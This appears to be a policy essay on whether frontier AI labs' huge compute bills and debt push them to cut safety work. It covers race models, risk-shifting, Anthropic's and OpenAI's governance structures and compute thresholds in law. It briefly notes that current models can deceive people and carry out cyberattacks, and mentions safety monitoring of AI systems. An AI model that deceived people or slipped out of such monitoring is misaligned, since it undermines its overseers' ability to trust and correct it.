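Kahn quotes a passage in which Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its computing commitments. Critics argue that this makes it hard for a company to be cautious, because it loses sales when a model is late but still has to pay its bills. Managers know this when a safety team asks for more time. Even managers who aren't reckless might cut a six-week test to three weeks if they doubt that the last three would find anything, and large bills give them an incentive to doubt it. If every lab has similar bills, each must also expect its rivals to cut their tests.

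### Who holds the view

Anthropic's chief executive accepts part of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives could worsen the risks of AI, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or bioterrorism. He called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic committed to the first step, giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but Amodei left limits on speed to agreements among companies and governments. Mowshowitz similarly interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that speeds up AI research.

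In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but uses the point against him. Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks that a few companies racing for market share and investors' cash will produce the worst possible outcomes. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

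Karpf also expects money to weaken outside checks. He argues that evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of an employee's pay will eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators on full pay would depend on the company's own backers. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. Bank supervisors also work inside the firms they watch, but governments put them there and can impose heavy fines.

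Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, put more weight on the constraints that executives face. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October, Bengio (2026) wrote that shareholders, profit incentives and the race all limit what chief executives can do, and that safety work sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He did not accept this as an excuse and urged safety-minded staff to leave. The letter was also a recruitment appeal for LawZero, the non-profit he founded, which has no shareholders.

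In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. This is useful testimony about how people at a lab see their situation. But Benton, Karpf and Bengio do not describe a particular test that managers cut short to save money, so their case depends heavily on whether the incentives work as they say.

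### The cost of delay

A simple calculation makes delay look extremely expensive. If the $475 billion of cloud commitments that Kahn counted at Anthropic ran evenly over ten years, six weeks of capacity would cost

$475 billion ÷ 10 × 6/52 ≈ $5.5 billion

Of the four largest contracts, only Amazon's lasts ten years. The others run for between three and a little over seven. Sean spreads each cloud minimum over the life of its contract, which gives about $34.2 billion a year for Google, Amazon and Microsoft together. The original SpaceX agreement adds $15 billion a year, bringing the cost of the four contracts to about $5.7 billion per six weeks. The ten-year assumption therefore gives nearly the right answer, but by luck. EconoTimes reported a wider payment schedule with much larger payments that rise over time.

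| Basis | Per year | Per six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| $475bn spread evenly over ten years | $47.5bn | $5.5bn |
| Three cloud minimums and the original SpaceX agreement | $49.2bn | $5.7bn |
| All obligations due from October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $8.2bn |
| Average of all obligations from October 2027 to December 2030 | $117bn | $13.5bn |

However, none of these sums is the cost of a delay, because Anthropic owes the money whether or not it releases a model on time. A delay costs what the company would otherwise have gained:

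cost of delay = profit lost by selling the older model for longer + value of any chips left with nothing useful to do

Idle chips are the smaller part of the cost of halting a final training run. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, or about $4.6 billion per six weeks. If about 73 per cent went on research and other work besides serving customers, as in the first half of the year, that work cost about $3.3 billion per six weeks. Final training runs are estimated to take 10 to 23 per cent of such spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same range holds for Anthropic, a six-week halt to a final run would waste $0.3–0.8 billion with the chips doing nothing.

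Anthropic would probably have found other uses for chips freed from a training run. It was short of capacity that quarter, so it could have used them to serve customers, run other experiments or replace some of the short-term rentals that Rijo described. If a lab has finished training and is holding a model back for tests, it can move the training chips to the next project straight away.

Lost sales could be much larger. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent between the second and third quarters. If new models caused all of that growth, and a six-week delay had pushed it back by six weeks, third-quarter revenue would have been about $14.2 billion instead of $17.0 billion. The $2.8 billion loss would recur in later quarters, and grow with the business, until the company caught up. This probably overstates the effect, since some of the growth must have come from new customers for existing models.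 But the calculation leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the delay and never return.

Fixed bills make lost sales more dangerous because the company cannot cut its costs to match. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before approving a launch, a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe customers, and what would happen to cash and executives' pay. Sharma, who sits on an OECD expert group on AI risk, argues that a board with no money set aside for a pause has already biased the decision towards release.

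Anthropic would easily pass the cash part of this test. About $17.4 billion of its obligations fall due in an average 90 days of the coming year, and its cash would cover that several times over even with no sales. The exit clause in the original SpaceX agreements would not help much, because the notice period is as long as the delay. For now, a delay threatens Anthropic's growth much more than its survival. OpenAI could absorb a delay less easily, because it is burning cash and needs investors to keep believing in its growth.

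### Competition for customers and capital

Even a lab that can afford to wait may fear what its rivals will do in the meantime. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because customers disliked several of its releases, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Others attributed the slowdown to the season, and the shortage of capacity probably contributed. If Mowshowitz is right, a lab can lose ground to its rivals within a single quarter.

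Funders can add their own deadlines. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion, of which up to $20 billion depends on milestones, according to inter.capital. Such terms can make a short delay disproportionately expensive. For example, if a lab needs a new model to reach a revenue target by the end of December and safety tests push the release into February, the lab could lose access to billions of dollars even though it would have met the target in spring.

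Competition can also be a factor in the safety decision itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a published framework that links dangerous capabilities to required tests, safeguards or pauses. Sharma points out that the company may justify going ahead by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers already impose. The board and an independent trust must both approve any case that relies heavily on this argument. The argument may be sound for each lab that uses it, but the total risk could still grow if several labs do.

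Labs could escape this trap by slowing down together. Benton warns that companies that agreed to do so would currently risk antitrust liability, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support.

### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to develop AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s and the highest score wins, so every precaution makes a team less likely to finish first.

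The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

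s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ = 1, this gives:

| Number of teams | Disaster risk when e = 1 | Disaster risk when e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

More teams make the race more dangerous. With two teams at e = 1 and s = 0.5, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 from its better chance of winning and loses 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005 from the added danger, so it has no reason to change. With five teams, the gain is still 0.005, but the loss is only 0.01 ÷ 5 = 0.002 because the team will probably not be the one that builds the AI. Every team therefore keeps cutting until s reaches 0.2.

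The risk is higher when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams at µ = 1 and e = 1, it is 50 per cent if neither team knows any capabilities, and 67 per cent if each knows only its own or if both capabilities are public. In the public case, the leader takes risks when the runner-up is close behind. Frontier labs publish test results for their models, so their situation is closer to the public case than to the one in which teams know nothing.

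In the model, more teams mean more danger, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. This lowers the risk only when capability matters much more than risk-taking, and the reduction can be tiny. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so the formula is more useful for working out whether a change would raise or lower the risk than for forecasting its size. Armstrong and colleagues did not include money, but high costs could plausibly affect both n and e. They reduce the number of teams by keeping newcomers out, and they make losing worse for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars to repay, which has the same effect as greater enmity. If rising costs cut the field from five teams to three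 but doubled e from 0.5 to 1, the risk at µ = 1 would increase from 60 to 67 per cent. If e stayed at 0.5, the risk would fall to 33 per cent. Capital intensity therefore does not always make a race more dangerous, even under assumptions that favour the pessimists.

### What debt does to the owners' incentives

Debt can make a gamble attractive to shareholders even when it is bad for the company as a whole. Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed this problem, now known as risk-shifting, in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Shareholders keep whatever remains after the company pays its lenders, and under limited liability they can lose no more than they invested. So they collect most of the gains if a gamble succeeds, while lenders bear much of the loss if it fails.

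Suppose a lab owes $100 billion and must choose between testing a model fully and releasing it early:

| | Full testing | Early release |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $110bn for certain | $150bn or $40bn, equally likely |
| Average value | $110bn | $95bn |
| Average left for shareholders | $10bn | $25bn |
| Average left for lenders | $100bn | $70bn |

Early release lowers the company's value by $15 billion on average, but shareholders gain $15 billion because lenders lose $30 billion. Without the debt, shareholders would own the whole company and choose full testing.

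Lenders can anticipate this and charge more interest or write limits on the company's behaviour into the loan. Jensen and Meckling argued that owners therefore bear much of the cost in advance. But a loan contract usually protects the lender's money, so it would restrain an unsafe release only if the lender expected it to threaten repayment.

The temptation is strongest when a company is close to failure and its shareholders have little left to lose. Anthropic is far from that point. inter.capital valued the company at $965 billion when it filed to go public, so a disaster would cost shareholders a great deal. Most of its obligations are contracts for future capacity, not loans it has already spent, although they would hurt shareholders in much the same way if revenue collapsed.

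Some of Anthropic's financing does resemble ordinary debt. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes cover chip rent and carry 9 per cent interest, which Anthropic adds to the balance instead of paying in cash. Every $10 billion left unpaid for five years would grow to about $15.4 billion. This delays and increases the financial pressure on the company, so its incentive to gamble may be weak in 2026 but much stronger near the end of the decade if growth disappoints.

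Limited liability creates a similar problem with the public, which, unlike lenders, has no loan contract and cannot charge interest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Consider a debt-free company worth $200 billion with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $2 billion because they cannot lose more than the company is worth. A $3 billion safety measure that removed the risk would be worth paying for from society's point of view, but not from the owners'. If the company owed $150 billion, its owners would have only $50 billion at stake, and their expected loss would drop to $0.5 billion.

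Debt can also change how a company treats its competitors. *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (1986), by James Brander and Tracy Lewis, shows this with a model in which two firms choose how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before they know how strong the market will be. Suppose moderate production earns a firm $19 billion in a strong market and $5 billion in a weak one, while aggressive production earns $20 billion and $2 billion. If the two markets are equally likely, moderate production earns more on average, $12 billion compared with $11 billion.

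Now suppose the firm owes $6 billion. In a weak market it defaults whichever plan it chose, so its shareholders care only about the strong market. They average $6.5 billion from moderate production and $7 billion from aggressive production, so they choose to produce aggressively. A rival that sees the debt knows this and cuts its own output. Each firm therefore has a reason to borrow in order to look threatening. When both do so, both produce more and earn less than they would without debt.

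For a frontier lab, aggressive production could mean ordering more compute or releasing models more often. Applying the result to safety is an inference, because Brander and Lewis studied output rather than precautions. Their result also depends on how firms compete. Dean Showalter, in a comment on their paper (1995), found that when firms compete on price and are uncertain about demand, debt can lead them to compete less aggressively by charging more. Labs compete on price, capacity and quality at once, so it is unclear from the theory whether debt would make them more or less aggressive.

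Both theories assume that managers serve shareholders. Anthropic's structure loosens that link, according to the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders.

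This structure legally allows Anthropic's leaders to accept a costly delay but does not require them to. Mowshowitz notes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 per cent of a defined class of votes for a year. Experts told the Associated Press that the company also has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

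### Whether safety always slows a lab down

Some safety work also improves the product, contrary to the race model's assumption that a team can become safer only by becoming slower. An AI agent that ignores instructions or cheats on its tasks is both dangerous and a poor product, so a lab that fixes the fault may win customers. But hardly any customers would notice if a lab skipped tests for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The lab pays for these tests while outsiders receive most of the benefit, so financial pressure is most likely to reduce this kind of work.

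The risk in the model depends heavily on how much safety slows a team down. If the score were c − s/2, precautions would still reduce a team's lead, but only half as much, and the equilibrium level of safety would double, up to the maximum of 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk would fall from 80 to 60 per cent for five teams and from 50 per cent to zero for two.

The value of extra time also depends on how a lab uses it. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly, and he believes another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Amodei is right, rushing harms safety more now than it did three years ago, when labs' bills were smaller and gave them less reason to rush.

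Labs also have non-financial reasons to hurry. According to Bengio, each American company believes it must reach self-improving AI first because only it would use the technology morally, and the companies also fear that China will get there before the United States. Benton's former colleagues feared that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. These motives would remain even if no lab had any debt. Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it has a rich parent company but many of the same rivals. If debt were the main cause of haste, Google DeepMind should be noticeably more willing than OpenAI to delay a model. If the two behave alike, competition and ambition are more likely explanations.

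## The view that commercial success can pay for safety

Anthropic's leaders agree that racing is dangerous, but they believe a lab has to compete if it wants to make AI safer. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. The founders therefore set out to build carefully and still succeed commercially, to start what they call a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. If this works, sales pay for research that few charities could afford, and rivals adopt the same precautions because customers or lawmakers come to expect them.

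### Why a cautious lab would want to lead

Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains its governance, that effective safety research depends on building frontier models and that commercial success greatly helps pay for them. Outsiders can rent access to a finished model, but a lab that trains its own can also change the training and check whether that fixes a fault.

Customers can also push a lab towards caution. Anthropic points out that customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms that reflect what a deal costs them. A bank buying an AI agent, for example, can demand evidence that the agent will not leak account details, and can switch to a rival if it does. An insurer could charge more to cover a product that fails often. But the general public has no contract with the lab, and Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve the public worse as the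 possible harm to outsiders grows. Insurance also has limits. Nolan reported Anthropic's warning that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, which implies that premiums would discourage common failures much better than rare disasters.

A lab at the frontier may also have more influence over rivals and lawmakers. Amodei has called on governments to require other frontier companies to give outside evaluators the access that Anthropic has promised. If a leading company already provides this access, its competitors will find it harder to claim that the rule is impractical. Still, his call for legislation implies that competition alone does not spread good practice.

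### What labs disclose about safety spending

Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gives no number. In September 2026 the company published an estimate for one week in July. Safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, and AI-driven research about 12 per cent. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if companies agree to slow down together.

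The 6 per cent can be turned into a rough sum of money. If work other than serving customers still took about 73 per cent of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter, safety compute cost

$9.9 billion × 0.73 × 0.06 ≈ $0.43 billion a quarter

or about $1.7 billion a year. That is roughly a third of what OpenAI spent on all its research compute in 2024. A lab with a tenth of Anthropic's research compute would have to devote 60 per cent of it to safety to match the sum. The calculation supports the claim that commercial success pays for safety, although it also implies that success pays for about sixteen times as much research of other kinds. And one week in July may not be typical.

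Safety work such as designing tests and reading through a model's answers takes skilled people and relatively little computing, so a lab that devotes 6 per cent of its compute to safety could have a much larger or smaller share of its staff working on it. No frontier lab appears to publish that staff share.

OpenAI has disclosed that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute it needs, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6 per cent, because it covers the monitoring of AI systems at work, while Anthropic's is a share of research. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a figure comparable to Anthropic's.

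Counting published papers does not reliably show how much of a lab's research is safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share from public research, but one commenter objected that labs rarely publish work that improves their best models, which makes safety's share look larger than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of general science, which makes its safety share look smaller than that of a lab with fewer interests.

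Better figures would require an audit. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work so that auditors can separate capabilities research from everything else. They think that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. An audit that accurate would easily detect the change in their example, where capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute. But it could miss a lab doubling or abandoning safety research that used only a few per cent of its compute.

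### Who can overrule the managers

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them for neglecting shareholders' interests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed this arrangement so that investors cannot simply replace a board that puts safety ahead of profit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) and *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describe the main powers below.

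| Who | Formal power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Does not manage the company or set its strategy |
| Anthropic's seven founders | Elect the other three directors and hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | Cannot choose the trust's four directors |
| Anthropic's public shareholders | Share the remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Cannot win a general vote against united founders |
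| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes every director of the company | Many of its own directors also sit on the company's board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's safety thresholds | The chief executive makes the initial decision |

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors some protection against losing investor lawsuits over costly safety decisions, as 凤凰网 explained in October, drawing on a TechCrunch report. But Anthropic acknowledges that this status does not make directors accountable to the public, which is why it created the trust. The trustees hold no shares, serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors.

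The founders' power comes from a single special share, which they hold jointly. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this share has no claim on profits and that the founders would keep their control of the vote even if they gave away 98 per cent of their other shares. If most founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split the same way as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Investors who wanted to remove a chief executive for delaying a profitable model would therefore have to win over the founders or the trust. The same structure would protect a reckless chief executive from shareholders who wanted more caution.

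Accounts differ on what the trust can stop. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust's influence is mostly indirect. It can replace directors, who can block a release or dismiss the chief executive, but this is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

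The trust does have a more direct say in the case Sharma noted, when the company justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks that rivals already impose. The position is less clear for other releases. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that leaves the decision to release a dangerous model to the board.

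The trust's majority is also fragile. At the end of October 2026, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, so its directors made up only three of the board's six members. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the rules in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie. Under those rules, Amodei could have decided any vote that split the trust's directors from the rest.

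Filling the seat would not entirely settle who controls the board. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of the trust's four seats and let employees decide, 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee under an exemption from the usual Nasdaq rules, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. In a serious dispute between the trust and the founders, an employee vote could therefore decide who has a majority of the board.

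Much also depends on who the trustees are. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. Another of the five, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Besides Shah, the current trustees are a former head of the US Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist, and one place is vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

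Critics have long suspected that shareholders could abolish the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this objection before Anthropic went public, when the company had not published the details. Anthropic had said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trust's consent. It defended this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, and said that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. An untested structure probably needs some way to be fixed, but shareholders could use the same provision to remove a trust that was working as intended.

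### OpenAI's foundation and its veto

OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept 26 per cent of the shares, but a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirmed the foundation's right to appoint and remove every director. The memorandum also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to require changes to safety procedures and to halt releases.

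On paper, the committee's veto is stronger than any power Anthropic's trust has. The committee can block a particular model's release without first replacing anyone or showing that the company broke its own rules. But to do so it has to disagree openly with the chief executive, Sam Altman, who, after an internal advisory group assesses the risks, decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

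The foundation's independence is harder to judge. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that directors who sit on both boards might find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this concern. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

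OpenAI's history gives a reason to doubt that formal powers are enough. In November 2023 its board used its authority to fire Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had fired him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns, so the episode did not test a safety veto. But it showed that people with no vote could get a board's decision reversed within days. A committee that halted a valuable release could face the same pressure.

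### Influence that share votes do not show

Anthropic's largest suppliers own valuable non-voting stakes in the company. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the stock and Google 13.4 per cent, according to Zinner. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, Google's stake would be worth about $200 billion, well above the $121.3 billion that Anthropic must spend with it by 2033. Google therefore has reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise, as well as to be paid on time. A catastrophe would hurt both the share price and the payments, and a long delay could too.

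Suppliers could exert more direct pressure through their contracts, which set conditions for funding and penalties for unpaid rent. Zinner stresses that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Some of these rights also matter less now because Google and AMD bought $12.5 billion of shares around the time of the listing, replacing the same amount of funding that Anthropic could have drawn only by meeting conditions.

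Both labs would still have to pay their bills if directors or a safety committee blocked a release. Managers could take that into account even if lenders had no seat on the board and never spoke to it. The labs' structures protect directors from being outvoted by shareholders, but offer little protection against running short of money.

### Whether a careful lab feeds the race

A careful lab is still one more competitor. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, with µ and e both set to 1 and no team knowing anyone's capability, adding a fourth team to a field of three raises the risk of disaster from 67 to 75 per cent. A race to the top could offset this by making precautions less costly to a team's chances of winning, for instance because customers start to reward them. If each unit of safety cost a team only three-quarters as much of its lead, the safety level with four teams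 would be

s = 1 ÷ (0.75 × 4) = 1/3

which brings the risk back to 67 per cent. On these assumptions, the newcomer has to make caution a quarter cheaper for every team just to undo the harm of joining.

Defenders reply that the race would have happened anyway. If Anthropic's founders had stayed out, much of the same talent and money might have gone to other labs, leaving the number of serious competitors unchanged. Nobody can observe that alternative history. Whether rivals have copied good practice is easier to check, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published safety commitments, appointed independent directors and set up safety committees. But OpenAI was seeking a state attorney general's approval for its restructuring when it accepted the memorandum that spells out its committee's power to halt a release, so at least some of the credit belongs to government pressure.

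In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost and building a relatively strong, though still inadequate, safety culture. He also thinks its very good models are not entirely a good thing. His verdict depends on how hard the safety problem is. If competent operations and real concern for safety are enough to solve it, having Anthropic at the frontier is valuable. If the problem is much harder, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone, and a somewhat more careful competitor does not change it much.

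### Whether safety money mostly serves the product

Another objection is that labs might have paid for much of their safety work anyway, because it also makes their products better. Anthropic sees this overlap as a strength, since it means that public benefit and commercial success usually go together. But the overlap also makes a lab's overall safety budget a poor guide to how much it spends on precautions that bring in no revenue. Anthropic's 6 per cent figure does not separate those precautions from work that also improves its products.

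In Gan's (2026) model, from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the overlap between safety and capability research also affects whether a lab should promise a fixed safety budget. The lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, the lab loses little by committing to safety's share of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

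Gan also asks where extra safety compute should come from. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers leaves the timetable unchanged. If customers would gain enough from the finished technology, delaying it would do more harm than taking compute from them. Otherwise, it makes sense to cut capability research as well.

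In Gan's baseline case, diverting compute from customers to safety work early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the risk was lower to begin with. The probability is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the danger accumulated over the whole period. H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, so the extra safety work removes nearly half the danger in both. That result depends on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has been able to measure. A lab with large fixed bills would also lose some of the revenue that pays for its compute.

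## The view that high cost makes frontier AI easier to govern

The spending that puts frontier AI labs under pressure to hurry may also make them easier to regulate. Supporters of compute governance, which means overseeing AI by monitoring or controlling computing hardware, point out that a frontier model requires a site with as much power as a city and chips that very few factories can make. Only a few companies can afford these, and they would struggle to hide them. A government that can monitor and restrict the machines labs need doesn't have to rely on the labs to be cautious.

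### Why regulators would start with compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other inputs to a model. They argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. They rate it high on all four properties and no other input high on any.

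Large training runs are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and only around 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellites can photograph such sites, but a photograph cannot show what the chips are doing, and some sites may be underground or inside other industrial buildings. To learn what photographs don't show, governments can require developers, and the cloud companies that rent chips to them, to declare large training runs.

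High cost also leaves financial records. Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai all had to disclose their compute spending when they sold shares. A state that directly funded a secret military project would not have to make such a disclosure.

Access to compute can be restricted because two users cannot use the same computing power at once, and whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else. Nobody can take back a published algorithm, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s. Export controls rely on this difference. A government that blocks sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment can limit a rival's capacity for frontier training even if the rival's researchers have read the same papers. Smuggling weakens the controls, and smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because they leave few formal records.

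Compute can be measured because chips have known speeds. A regulator can estimate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, and can then set a legal threshold as a number of operations. Researchers' skill is much harder to measure, and a law that tracked researchers would raise serious civil liberties questions.

The supply chain is narrow at several points. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Chip design has since become less concentrated, and Anthropic alone uses chips from four designers. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that a small number of factories still produce virtually all high-end AI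 chips. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave those factories, which would make an international chip registry or treaty far easier to verify, although chips already sold are harder to find.

These properties help governments oversee the training of a model much more than its use. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a copy leaks, whoever obtains it could run it almost anywhere. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on the use of AI cannot prevent the worst harms on their own, and that governments also need to oversee development.

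### The thresholds now in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model's developer. California and New York have set theirs at 10^26 operations, the size of the training run priced earlier at about $187 million. The EU has set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a run of that size would cost about $19 million.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
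|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the full duties | Any whose model counts as a systemic risk | Those with yearly revenue above $500m | Those with yearly revenue above $500m |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
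| Timing | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Enacted September 2025 | In effect from 1 January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model that crosses the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models that used less compute as posing a systemic risk. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, developers of systemic-risk models must test them (including by simulating attacks), assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

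The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of annual revenue. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion and its maximum fine about $1.5 billion. A six-week delay could cost it more than that in lost sales, so the threat of losing the European market is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

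It is uncertain how often the European Commission will use these powers. The Commission says it prefers informal compliance talks with developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy group Pour Demain found that the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate, and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

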